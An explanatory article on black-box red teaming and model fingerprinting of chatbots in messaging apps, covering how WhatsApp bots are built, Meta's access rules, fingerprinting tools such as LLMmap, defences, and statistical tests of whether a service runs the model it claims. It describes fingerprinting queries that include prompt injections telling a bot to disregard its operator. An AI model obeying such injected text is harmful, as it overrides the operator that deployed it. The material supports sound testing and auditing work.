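# Black-box red teaming of third-party chatbots on messaging platforms

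## How a chatbot in a messaging app is built, and what an outside tester can see

Many businesses, public bodies and individuals run chatbots inside messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Messenger. Most recent ones use a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a reply one small piece (a token) at a time. An operator, such as a shop, a ministry or a hobbyist, sets up the bot and is responsible for it. The operator is usually not the company that runs the app, and it usually rents the model from someone else.

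Black-box testing of such a bot means sending it messages and reading its replies, without access to its internals. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures by acting as a hostile or careless user might. The two are often combined, but either can be done without the other. A bank's engineers can red-team a bot even if they can read all of its settings, and a researcher who asks a bot the same harmless question fifty times to see how much the answers vary is doing black-box testing without red teaming.

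An outside tester's main difficulty is working out which part of the system caused a given behaviour, such as a refusal or a factual error. Software from three or four organisations may handle an exchange before the reply reaches the phone.

### One message, there and back

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has an assistant on WhatsApp. A customer asks it whether the station branch opens on Sunday and whether an order is ready to collect.

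The message first crosses WhatsApp's network, which Meta controls. To be reachable there, the pharmacy needs a WhatsApp business account. Meta also requires it to link that account to a second one, for billing and management, before it can use the API (the interface through which software sends and receives messages). Meta's servers then forward the customer's text in a webhook, an automatic web request that goes to a server the business has designated, as Meta's *WhatsApp webhooks* explains.

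That server may belong to the pharmacy or to a bot-building service that the pharmacy pays to run the entire chatbot. Under WhatsApp's *Business Terms for Service Providers*, WhatsApp is responsible for its network, business software and APIs, while the service company sets up each client's account, supplies the infrastructure and gives first-line support.

How the server reaches a model is best documented for websites. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, examined 17 plugins that put chatbots on public sites and found two arrangements. In one, the site's back end calls the model provider directly, using an access key that the site's owner pays for. In the other, the plugin company relays requests to the provider, manages the keys and gives its customers a dashboard for a periodic fee. All ten of the general-purpose commercial plugins worked the second way. A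 messaging bot can use either arrangement, since neither depends on the web page. A pharmacy whose bot runs through an intermediary may know little more about the model than the pharmacy's customers do.

Before anything goes to the model, the operator's or the service's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will use to produce its answer. The customer's question is often the smallest part. The context starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers normally do not see. The pharmacy's instructions might be to discuss only branches and orders and to pass questions about doses to a pharmacist. Earlier messages from the same conversation come next. The software may also search the pharmacy's documents and add passages that look relevant, such as the Sunday opening hours, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It may also add descriptions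 of tools, which are functions outside the model that the software can run at the model's request, such as an order lookup.

Each piece of the context normally carries a role label, such as system, user or tool. Model providers train their models to give system messages the most authority and to trust users' messages and retrieved text less. This ordering, called the instruction hierarchy, works only if the software applies the labels correctly. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied did not give outside content a low-trust label. The same model with the same system prompt can therefore behave differently on two bot-building services.

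A filter may check the text at this point and again after the model has answered. The pharmacy, the bot-building service and the model provider can each run one, so a single exchange can pass through several. The model provider runs the model, controls its training and can update it. Whoever configured the bot chose the model and its generation settings, and may have trained it further on the pharmacy's data.

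For the order question, the model first produces a request to use the lookup tool. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It then sends the finished text to Meta through an API request of the kind documented in *About the WhatsApp Business Platform*, and Meta delivers it to the phone. Meta may also be the model provider, since it offers businesses its own AI for generating replies to customers.

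Suppose the customer asks to buy a strong painkiller, and the bot replies that it cannot help with that here. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, in the version of September 2026, forbids businesses to use WhatsApp to sell or promote medical products or drugs, whether prescription or not, with limited exceptions for messages about some regulated goods in some countries. It also forbids telemedicine where local rules require more secure systems for health information. The pharmacy may have written the ban into the system prompt. But a filter could also have caught the name of the drug, the provider could have trained the model to decline such requests, or the search could have found no document on the subject. The customer could see the same reply in all four cases, so a tester who reports that "the model refused" is assuming one of at least four possible explanations.

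### With the operator's permission and without it

When the pharmacy commissions a test, it can agree the scope with the testers, warn its staff and set up a separate number so that the test doesn't affect real orders. It can give the testers the system prompt and logs at the start. It can also keep the test black-box by withholding them until the end, to learn how far a stranger would get, and then use them to check the testers' guesses.

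A tester without permission has the same access as any other customer. Nobody confirms the tester's guesses about the model or explains an odd reply. If the bot changes on the third day of a five-day test, the tester can detect the change only from the replies. The pharmacy can give permission only for itself, and the terms of service of Meta, the bot-building service and the model provider may also restrict what anyone sends through their systems.

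### What the messaging channel withholds

An outside tester can see the bot's replies, including any pictures or links, and how long they took to arrive. The tester can also see the business profile, for which Meta requires accurate contact details. Error messages can reveal the model provider. When Kaya and colleagues tried out bots on websites, some failed because they were "out of OpenAI quota". A WhatsApp operator's software may or may not let such a message through. The tester can also ask the bot what it is, though the answer may be unreliable, or try fingerprinting, which means inferring the model from the style of its replies.

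A developer with direct access to a model's API can see much more than a WhatsApp customer can. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs return these numbers. If the pharmacy's model gives "open" a probability of 0.62 after the words "On Sunday the branch is", a developer with such an API can read that figure from a single response. The customer sees only the word the system picked and has to estimate the probability by asking the same question many times. With *n* independent replies, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.62 × 0.38 / *n*), which is about five percentage points for a hundred replies. Reducing it to one point takes roughly 2,400 replies.

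Even then, the estimate reflects both the model and its sampling settings. The most familiar setting is temperature, which controls how strongly the system favours the most likely tokens. If "open" and "closed" are the only candidates, and "open" is three times as likely at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature squares those odds and makes "open" nine times as likely. The share of "open" replies rises from 75% to 90% with no change in the model. A developer usually sets the temperature, or at least knows it, but on WhatsApp the operator or the bot-building service has set it. A tester who counts 90 "open" replies in 100 therefore cannot tell whether the model strongly favours that answer or somebody chose a low temperature.

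A developer can also write the system message and make up earlier turns of the conversation to see how the model continues from them. What a WhatsApp customer types normally reaches the model only as a user message. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, eight of the 17 website plugins kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser and sent it with each new message, without checking whether anyone had altered it. A WhatsApp customer has no equivalent request to alter, because Meta's servers compose the webhook. This is one reason results from website bots may not carry over to messaging bots, even when the same company built both.

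A tester may be unable to start each trial with an empty history. In the simplest kind of API call, the model receives only what the developer sends, so every trial can start fresh. A WhatsApp chat is one long thread. The operator's software or a storage feature at the model provider keeps the history, and deleting the chat on the phone may not delete that copy. The tester does not know how many old messages still go into the context, or whether the software has summarized them. The first nineteen questions may change the answer to the twentieth, which would violate the assumption of independent replies in the calculation above.

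WhatsApp's 24-hour customer service window determines when a business may write freely to a customer. Each message from the customer opens or restarts the window, and once it closes, the business can send only templates that Meta has approved. The rule does not require the operator to erase what the bot has stored, so a closed window does not mean the bot has been reset.

A second account would give the tester a clean start, but it requires a second phone number. WhatsApp began introducing usernames in stages on 7 July 2026 (Twilio, 2026), and a username can hide a customer's number from a business. Even with a username, every account still needs a number, according to Vonage's *Understanding WhatsApp Usernames and BSUIDs*. When the number is hidden, the business gets an identifier that is unique to the customer and specific to that business (Meta, *Business-scoped user IDs*). The pharmacy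 can therefore still recognise a returning tester and connect Monday's questions with Thursday's. Fifty conversations with no shared history would take fifty numbers, unless the bot offers a way to start over.

The last difference from API access is volume. A developer who sends thousands of requests to a model pays for them, but on WhatsApp the operator pays for the replies to a tester. According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, since 1 October 2026 Meta has again charged businesses for each message they send in answer to a customer. The pharmacy would therefore pay for the 2,400 replies about Sunday opening, on top of whatever it pays for the model. This makes laboratory methods that need thousands of samples hard to use on a live messaging bot, and hard to justify without the operator's agreement.

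Finally, a person may write some of the replies. Meta lets businesses automate their replies within the 24-hour window only if customers also have a prompt and clear way to get help beyond the bot. This can be a transfer to a human agent in the same chat, a phone number, an email address, a web page, a support form or a visit to the shop. If the pharmacy uses in-chat transfer, a strange question may bring in a pharmacist, whose answer appears in the same thread, perhaps without a label. A tester who misses the change will mistake the pharmacist's judgement for the model's. The transfer also takes up the pharmacist's time, which a customer might have needed.

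### Which third-party bots there are to test

Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could message general-purpose assistants as well as businesses. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026) names ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller services Luzia and Poke. These third-party bots took questions on any subject, and for a tester they were much closer to a bare model than a pharmacy's assistant is.

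Meta changed its terms on 15 October 2025. The new clause, which 9to5Mac reprinted, barred "AI Providers" from the business service wherever AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", and let Meta decide whether it was primary or incidental. The rule applied immediately to new businesses and from January 2026 to those already on the platform. A WhatsApp spokesperson said that chatbots had strained systems not designed for them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions* (2025). Customer support was allowed throughout. The ban never applied to the pharmacy, because it sells medicines and its use of a chatbot to deal with customers is incidental.

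The ban left Meta AI, the company's own product, as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. On 4 March 2026 Meta revised its policy and readmitted rival assistants for a fee, which the Commission regarded as a ban in practice. On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, press release, 2026). Meta says it had already stopped charging assistants in the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) on 13 May, so the order added an obligation to keep access free.

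The order is provisional. It rests on a finding that Meta "at first sight" abused a dominant position, and it runs until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta called the order regulatory overreach and appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm representing the company. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressure on its systems justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

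ChatGPT left WhatsApp in January and returned in July, as Europa Press reported in *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026). Users across the European Economic Area can use it without a ChatGPT account, according to PCWPlus' *Visszatért a ChatGPT a WhatsAppra Magyarországon is*. Usage limits apply, and they may be higher for people who link an account. A tester who compares the WhatsApp version with ChatGPT's own app would have to account for these limits.

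Türkiye's competition authority imposed interim measures in June 2026 to protect rival assistants on WhatsApp, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*, and Meta added the country to its list in October. Meta's general rule is still to admit general-purpose assistants only where the law compels it to. As of December 2026, the rule applies as follows.

| Where the user is | General-purpose assistants from other companies | Meta's charge to the assistant's provider |
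|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Allowed | A fee for each message |
| Türkiye | Allowed | None |
| Everywhere else | Barred | Does not arise |

Meta lists these markets by telephone country code, which suggests that a tester's phone number, more than their location, determines which assistants they can reach. A researcher with an Indian or American number will find customer-service bots but no outside general-purpose assistant. Studies from before January 2026 may describe outside assistants that most of the world can no longer reach on WhatsApp.

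There are also gaps among the narrower bots, because Meta bars political parties, candidates, police forces and armies from its business platform and admits other government bodies only through an intermediary company. Meta can suspend a business immediately for breaking its terms, or end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so a bot that one team tested may be gone when another tries to repeat the work. The European assistants have the least certain access. If the General Court annuls the Commission's order, Meta's own rule would let it shut them out again wherever no national measure prevented it.

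## Laboratory experiments on identifying the model

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested whether asking a bot which model it runs on would identify the model. They used models whose identity they knew, and the method mostly failed. Only a few, mainly open-source ones, gave their own name or maker correctly, and only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, Upstage's SOLAR answered GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google's Gemma 7B answered LaMBDA, an older Google model. Such errors usually happen because developers train their models on text that other companies' models wrote, most often OpenAI's.

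Newer models do little better at identifying themselves. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models what they were, ten times each, through their APIs. Only 20 of the 250 replies (8%) named the exact model, and 63 (25%) named another company or its model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered GPT-5 all ten times, so consistency does not show that an answer is correct. About three-quarters of the replies at least pointed to the right company, which makes them a better guide to the maker than to the exact model.

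In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer as their own. Wrong answers tend to name famous companies, mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google according to *STEMMA* (2026), so a bot that names OpenAI as its maker gives weaker evidence than one that names a small developer. Self-report was most accurate in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), where four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before they answer) gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model. But all four came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so a tendency to name famous companies would have improved their results.

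The operator of a live bot can also put any name it likes in the system prompt, so the pharmacy's assistant may give the pharmacy's brand as its name.

### How LLMmap turns replies into a signature

Fingerprinting works even if everything the model writes about itself is false, because it needs only consistent differences between models. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls fingerprinting active when the tester can choose the questions and passive when the tester can only read answers to questions outside their control. LLMmap, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, is an active method. It is named after Nmap, a program that can identify a distant computer's operating system from how it responds to unusual network traffic.

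Pasquini and colleagues set two criteria for a useful question. Replies should differ between models, and they should stay much the same when one model runs under different system prompts, sampling settings or surrounding software. If *d* measures how far apart two replies are, its average should be as large as possible between different models and as small as possible between two set-ups of the same model. A simple arithmetic question fails the first criterion because nearly every model gives the same answer. An open request for a poem fails the second because one model may write something different every time.

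The researchers started with about 50 candidate questions, some their own and some that ChatGPT generated from their examples. A search then selected eight, adding whichever question raised accuracy most at each step. A question that did badly alone could still be chosen if it helped identify models that the others handled poorly.

Several of the eight messages ask about the model's maker or its training. The answers are often wrong, but different models tend to give different wrong answers. Another message makes a request that safety training teaches models to refuse, which is useful because the wording of a refusal varies between models and hardly depends on the system prompt. Others ask questions to which safety training produces firm, predictable answers, and one mixes languages. Three of the eight carry a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the model follow the tester and disregard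 the operator. The injection reduces the influence of the unknown system prompt, and it raised accuracy by 4% for one question about the model's maker.

A text-embedding model then turns each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network combines the eight question-and-reply pairs into a single list of 384 numbers, which serves as the bot's signature. The network can run on an ordinary computer.

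For closed-set identification, the network's final layer always picks one of the models it was trained to recognize, so it misidentifies any bot running a different model.

Open-set identification drops that layer. The researchers trained the network on pairs of conversations until signatures from the same model lay close together, even under different system prompts, and signatures from different models lay far apart. To identify a bot, the software searches a database for the stored signature nearest to the bot's, measured by the angle between the vectors. Anyone can add a model by questioning it and storing its signature, without retraining the network.

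The lookup returns the nearest entry even when the bot's model is not listed. Pasquini and colleagues found that a single cut-off distance could not reliably detect unlisted models, because typical distances varied from model to model. They instead built a small classifier that uses summary statistics of the distances to all the stored signatures (the mean, minimum, variance and so on) to predict whether the bot's model is listed.

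### Results on simulated applications

Pasquini and colleagues ran the tool only on applications they had built themselves, and they ask others to get the owner's permission before using it. Each application combined one of 42 model versions with a system prompt, a temperature and another sampling setting. About a fifth also used retrieval-augmented generation or chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step. Six of the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other 36 were models that anyone could download. The researchers used half of their 60 system prompts for training and the other half for testing, so the test measured whether signatures still identified the model under instructions that were new to the network.

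| Test of LLMmap | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Closed-set, first three questions | about 90% |
| Closed-set, all eight questions | 95% |
| Open-set, models used in training | 91% |
| Open-set, models added after training | 81% |
| Deciding whether a model is on the list | 82% |

The 81% figure matters most to a tester today, because most of the models a new bot might use were released after the original training. To measure it, the researchers left each of the 42 models out of training in turn, then stored its signature and checked whether the lookup found it. Accuracy for individual models ranged from 72% to 88%. Ten other models, including IBM's Granite and TII's Falcon 3, were not used to choose the questions, and accuracy on them averaged 82%.

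LLMmap was least accurate at distinguishing closely related models. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the lowest closed-set accuracy, about 85%, mainly because LLMmap confused it with models such as Smaug, a version of Llama that another company had trained further.

The figures could be lower for a messaging bot because it differs from these simulations. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation, whereas a WhatsApp bot may still have the previous seven exchanges in its context. Their main tests had no filter between the questions and the model. Their example system prompts are also only a few sentences long, much shorter than those many businesses write.

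### Newer models and longer instructions

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested LLMmap under harder conditions. They ran 12 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, with 18 system prompts each, for 216 cases. Ten of the prompts came from public collections of service-style instructions, and most of these were several times longer than the six taken from LLMmap's own set.

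LLMmap's first choice was correct in 36.6% of cases when it had 27 candidate models and took its reference signatures from one general system prompt. With the same setup, the correct model was among its top five choices in 74% of cases. Its first choice was correct in 57.4% of cases when the references covered many system prompts and the only candidates were the 12 hidden models.

Li and colleagues were comparing LLMmap with their own method and had little reason to get the best results from LLMmap. They also changed the models and the prompts together, so it is unclear which change caused the drop from 81%. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and the test conditions are closer to those of a real business bot.

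Filters can also block the questions used to identify a model. Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight questions through two common filters that look for attempts to manipulate a model. One rejected three of the questions and the other rejected four. A third filter, which checked whether a question fitted the bot's subject, rejected 133 of 144 attempts across the 18 system prompts. If the pharmacy had such a filter, its bot would send the same stock refusal to nearly every question, and the tester would be fingerprinting the filter instead of the model.

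Their alternative, AdaptPrint, stays on the bot's subject. A helper model writes a question in the bot's field that should lead to a fairly predictable explanation. The tester sends it to the bot and to every candidate model and compares the replies. Each candidate then continues the opening of the bot's reply, and the software compares the continuation with what the bot wrote. Finally, the bot and the candidates all get a follow-up question based on the earlier exchange. The reasoning is that the bot's reply already reflects the hidden system prompt, so a candidate that starts from that reply needs less information about the prompt.

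AdaptPrint's first choice was right in 80.6% of cases with three starting questions (six messages to the bot), and in 56% to 66% with a single starting question, depending on the question. The subject filter rejected only 3 of its 54 questions.

Several other teams report higher accuracy on current models, but in easier settings. Yan and colleagues identified 25 models with 99.0% accuracy from ten multiple-choice questions that have no single right answer. Asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, for example, two models picked red in all twenty trials and two others always picked blue. The method is meant to help website operators identify the model behind a visiting AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. The questions are presented as a check that the visitor is human, so the agent answers them in order to pass. A customer-service bot has no such reason to answer and may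 steer the customer back to prescriptions.

Some further tests bear directly on messaging. In four real agent programs, accuracy from ten answers fell to 94.1% on average, and to 67% for Claude Sonnet 5 inside OpenClaw, which adds an instruction not to trust outside content. A few added lines of instruction can therefore change a model's preferences enough to hide which model it is, at least until the tester collects more answers. With thirty answers, accuracy for that pair rose to 96.5%.

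Yan and colleagues also tried leaving earlier questions and answers in the context, as a chat thread does, while using reference answers collected one at a time. After ten questions, they identified the model correctly in 89% of cases, but in only 60% for the worst of the seven models. After thirty, they identified it correctly in every case. The percentages are rough because each model had only ten runs, but they suggest that a tester who cannot clear the thread needs more questions.

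Very short answers can be enough to identify a model if it is on a list of known candidates. *Forty Questions* (2026) used forty one-word answers to pick out the model from 94 candidates and was correct 92.5% of the time. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) used a single answer, a fixed-length sequence of whole numbers, and matched 701 of 756 answers (93%) to the correct model among 51 candidates.

The method in *One Sequence Is Enough* made systematic mistakes. It attributed 57% of single answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the share rose to 78% when it had five answers. More data normally reduces error, but here it increased error because the two versions were so alike. A tester can therefore trust the family name more than the version number.

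Passive fingerprinting can work too, at least with few candidates. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a trained classifier identified, with 97.1% accuracy, which of five chat systems had written a text. With only formatting marks such as headings and bold type, accuracy was 73.1%. Messaging apps support less formatting than web pages, and an operator's software may strip it out, so a tester on WhatsApp could have fewer of these marks to work with.

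High scores also need checking on fresh data. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a method that counted the tokens in a prompt to judge whether two services used related models. It made no errors on the examples its developers had used to build it. On new pairs, it could take a usable measurement only half the time, and among the pairs it could measure, it detected only half of those that were related. WhatsApp customers could not use the method anyway, because they cannot see token counts.

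### When the operator has adapted the model

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, September 2026) reports the lowest score for LLMmap. The study tested it on 22 models that developers had made from other models, and the task was to identify each one's direct parent among 19 candidates. LLMmap ranked the parent first in 5 cases, compared with about one expected from guessing, and in the top three in 11.

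This task differs from the one in LLMmap's own tests, where the database held a signature of the exact model behind the application. Zeng and colleagues removed that model from the candidates, so the right answer was always a different model, and its other close relatives remained among the candidates. In ten cases the child was the parent after instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to follow requests. The raw parent may respond to LLMmap's questions with text that hardly resembles an answer. In six others the child was a quantised copy, which stores the parent's numbers less precisely to save memory.

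So the result of 5 out of 22 is weak evidence about whether LLMmap can recognise an off-the-shelf model behind a pharmacy's bot. It is stronger evidence about bots whose operator, or bot-building service, has trained a model further on its own data. The tester will have no signature for that private version and can at best identify the model it was trained from.

How well a test identifies the original model behind an adapted version seems to depend on how much the extra training changed. Pasquini and colleagues compared five adapted versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. A version altered to stop it refusing requests stayed closest, because its other answers barely changed. A version trained on medical text moved furthest away and began to name OpenAI as its maker. Li and colleagues tried AdaptPrint on two adapted versions of the same model, each under six sampling settings, and it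 found the original in 8 of 12 cases. Both versions were trained with a light method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues found all 22 parents with their own method, which uses the probabilities that a model gives to four answer options, over 13,594 inputs for each model. Someone testing a bot through a messaging app cannot see those probabilities or send that many messages.

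### How often a named model is right

The accuracy figures so far mostly describe bots whose model is on the list. A survey of real bots will also include bots whose model is not on it, and the method can give wrong names for many of these even if it performs as well as it did in the laboratory.

Suppose a tester runs LLMmap on 1,000 bots. The tester first checks whether each bot's model is listed, and looks up the model's name only if the bot passes. Assume the check is right 82% of the time for both listed and unlisted models, and the lookup correctly names 91% of the listed models that pass.

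| Outcome | 300 bots run unlisted models | 600 bots run unlisted models |
|---|---|---|
| Listed model, right name | 522 | 298 |
| Listed model, wrong name | 52 | 30 |
| Listed model, rejected | 126 | 72 |
| Unlisted model, wrong name | 54 | 108 |
| Unlisted model, rejected | 246 | 492 |
| Share of names that are right | 83% | 68% |

If *u* is the share of bots on unlisted models, the share of names that are correct is 0.82 × 0.91 × (1 − *u*) divided by [0.82 × (1 − *u*) + 0.18 × *u*]. Both columns use the same method and differ only in the mix of bots, which the tester does not know.

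The example assumes that the check is 82% accurate on both listed and unlisted models. Pasquini and colleagues report only an overall accuracy of 82%, from a test on ten new models in which half the cases were listed and half were not. A check that accepted 95% of listed models and caught 69% of unlisted ones would also score 82%, but the shares of right names in the example would then be about 80% and 61%. The example also assumes that the lookup is equally accurate on accepted and rejected bots, and that the laboratory accuracy holds on live bots. The last assumption is the weakest. If the lookup gets only 57% of listed models right, the better of LLMmap's two results in the test by Li and colleagues, barely half the names are right even with 300 unlisted bots.

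Better checks for unlisted models prevent many wrong identifications. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error for their multiple-choice method, using thirty questions, 20 listed models and 5 unlisted ones. At a setting meant to wrongly reject 5% of listed models, the method rejected 90% of unlisted models and correctly named 95% of listed ones. At those rates, about 95% of the names it gave would be correct with 300 unlisted bots, and about 86% with 600. The tester can make the check stricter, but more listed models will then go unnamed.

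A longer list reduces the number of unlisted bots but makes each one harder to catch, probably because the list holds more models that an unlisted one might resemble. At the same setting and with only 5 models on the list, Yan and colleagues caught 98% of the unlisted ones. Lists also go out of date. None of the 25 models in their 2026 test is among LLMmap's original 42. They estimate that adding a model to their own list costs between $4.50 and $17, so upkeep is cheap for models that anyone can buy access to, but versions that operators have trained privately cannot be added.

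A tester who only wants to check an operator's claim about which model its chatbot runs on can use statistical tests that do not require a list of every alternative model.

### Defences

An operator that knows which questions to expect can make its model much harder to identify. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a defence that scanned outgoing replies for the name of the model or its maker, and for stock refusal phrases. When it found either, it replaced the reply with a fixed sentence or with an answer from another model picked at random. Replacing only these two kinds of reply cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model's answers lowered accuracy more than the fixed sentence did, because they pointed towards the wrong model.

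The protection failed when the researchers replaced the blocked kinds of question with others, and accuracy returned to roughly its earlier level. They also tried sets of thirty everyday tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or summarising a paragraph, drawn at random from a public collection. These gave less information per question, but accuracy eventually reached about 90%. A general-purpose assistant could hardly refuse such requests and remain useful, but the pharmacy's bot could refuse most of them because nobody expects it to handle them.

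*Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) proposes a defence that does not restrict which questions a tester can ask. A second model rewords each reply before the user sees it, to remove the style while keeping the meaning. The more the wording changes, the greater the risk that the meaning changes too. For a pharmacy, an altered dose or opening time could be worse than a tester learning the model's name. The operator would also pay for a second model on every message.

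Ordinary design choices can have the same effect by accident. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists system prompts, filters, random sampling and changes to the model over time among the things that disturb a behavioural fingerprint. Li and colleagues add routing, in which a service sends different questions to different models. Their method assumes that one model answers throughout a session. If the pharmacy's bot uses a cheap model for opening hours and a stronger one for questions about orders, the tester may combine replies from both into one signature that matches neither.

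## Statistical tests of whether a service runs the model it claims

Verification tests a claim about which model a service runs, unlike identification, which tries to match an unknown model to a list of candidates. Suppose the pharmacy's bot-building service says the assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester can put the same questions to the service and to the genuine model through a trusted API, then check whether the two sets of replies come from the same source. This can reveal a mismatch even if the substitute is a private or brand-new model.

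The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference would give every possible reply with the same probability. Two sets of replies from one model differ slightly by chance, so the test calculates the probability (the p-value) that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. At that limit, checking 200 honest services should produce about ten false alarms. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the service does differ. Power rises with the number of replies and the size of the difference. A service that passes may run the claimed model, or the test may have had too little power to detect the difference.

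### Comparing a service with a local copy

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that works only for models anyone can download, because the tester has to run a genuine copy. For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, the tester collects one reply from the service and 100 from the copy.

At each step of a reply, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply full of unlikely words scores high. The tester then finds where the score of the service's reply falls among those of the 100 reference replies. If the service runs the same model as the copy, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere, and over 100 prompts the positions should spread evenly. If it runs a different model, they bunch together. Each prompt goes to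 the service only once and looks like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider would struggle to spot the test and send it to the genuine model.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced between none and all of their replies with a substitute model's, and used 500 trials to estimate the test's power. Averaged over those shares, power was between 0.39 and 0.64 when the substitute was a heavily quantised (4-bit) copy of the same model. The test mostly missed 8-bit copies, with power of only 0.05 to 0.13.

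Power averaged 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider kept the model but added a hidden system prompt meant to remove its safety limits. This sensitivity is useful for auditing an API, but it makes results from the pharmacy's bot harder to interpret, because the pharmacy's own legitimate instructions could also cause a rejection.

Small formatting changes can also cause some tests to flag a provider. Model equality testing, an earlier method, compared replies character by character and flagged one live provider of a Mistral model in every trial. The provider's API was dropping the space at the start of each reply. After the space was restored, the method flagged the provider in 21% of trials. The rank-based test had flagged it in 19%.

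### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint"; Fang, Feng et al., 2026) proposes a test intended to tolerate changes in instructions and settings. It uses moderately obscure numerical facts on which a model keeps repeating one answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models tend not to share. Common facts are less useful because most models know them, and on very obscure facts a model may give a different number each time.

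The claimed model generates candidate questions, and the software keeps those the model answers consistently under varied prompts and settings. The tester then asks the genuine model these questions once more to measure how often its answers differ from its earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this disagreement rate was 1.3%, or about three of 224 answers. Because the measured rate could be too low by chance, KBF uses the 99% upper confidence bound, here about 4.4%. The test would then reject a service's claim to run Sonnet only if about 16 or more of its 224 answers (7%) were mismatches.

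The researchers tested KBF on every pairing of 16 commercially served models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price tier, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. If those 16 checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 17% would still produce no false alarms one time in twenty. With 28 more checks in September 2026, also without false alarms, that rate falls to about 7%.

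A harder trial tested five models under six configurations, including a customer-support role, a medical-triage role with retrieved documents, and several temperatures. KBF again raised no false alarms in 30 checks and caught all 60 substitutions. Model equality testing also caught all 60 but raised 29 false alarms. Fang and colleagues chose the configurations and were comparing their own method with rivals. Still, asking for stable facts plausibly reduces the effect of a system prompt, which usually changes a bot's tone and subject more than its answers about dates or distances.

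### When a substitute handles only part of the traffic

A service may send some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. If the cheaper model answers 15% of requests, chosen at random, the probability that the advertised model answers all *n* of a tester's messages is 0.85 to the power *n*. For 19 messages that is 0.046, so the tester has a 95% chance of receiving at least one reply from the cheaper model.

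The tester cannot see which replies come from a substitute model, and the genuine model could have written many of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) defines a "tell" as a reply that is more unusual for the genuine model than a preset cut-off. If 15% of messages go to the substitute and one in five of its replies is a tell, each message has a 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% chance of bringing a tell from the substitute. The chance of getting at least one is 44% after 19 messages and reaches 95% after 99.

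One odd reply is weak evidence that a service has substituted another model, because the genuine model also writes them. If the genuine model does so once in fifty messages, an honest service has an 86% chance of producing at least one odd reply in 99 messages. The tester therefore has to compare rates. If a service sends 15% of messages to a substitute that replies oddly 20% of the time, its overall rate is 4.7% (0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 20%), compared with 2% for an honest service. Distinguishing those rates with 5% false alarms and 95% power takes roughly 460 messages, about 24 times as many as it takes to reach the substitute at least once.

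IRIS, a test by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, repeatedly asks the service for short random strings, such as a sequence of digits. Models differ in which strings they tend to produce, so a classifier trained on known models can score how untypical each string is of the claimed model. Before contacting the service, the tester runs a small pilot on known models to decide how many requests to send. The test needs many short replies rather than one long one because the digits within a reply depend on each other.

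The researchers mixed stored replies from 17 commercial models to simulate a service that replaced 30% of its traffic. With 80 requests, IRIS had an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough for the test. The other 54 included closely related models, which are likely choices for an unannounced downgrade. When the substitute was among the known models, IRIS's estimate of the share of replaced traffic was typically off by about four percentage points.

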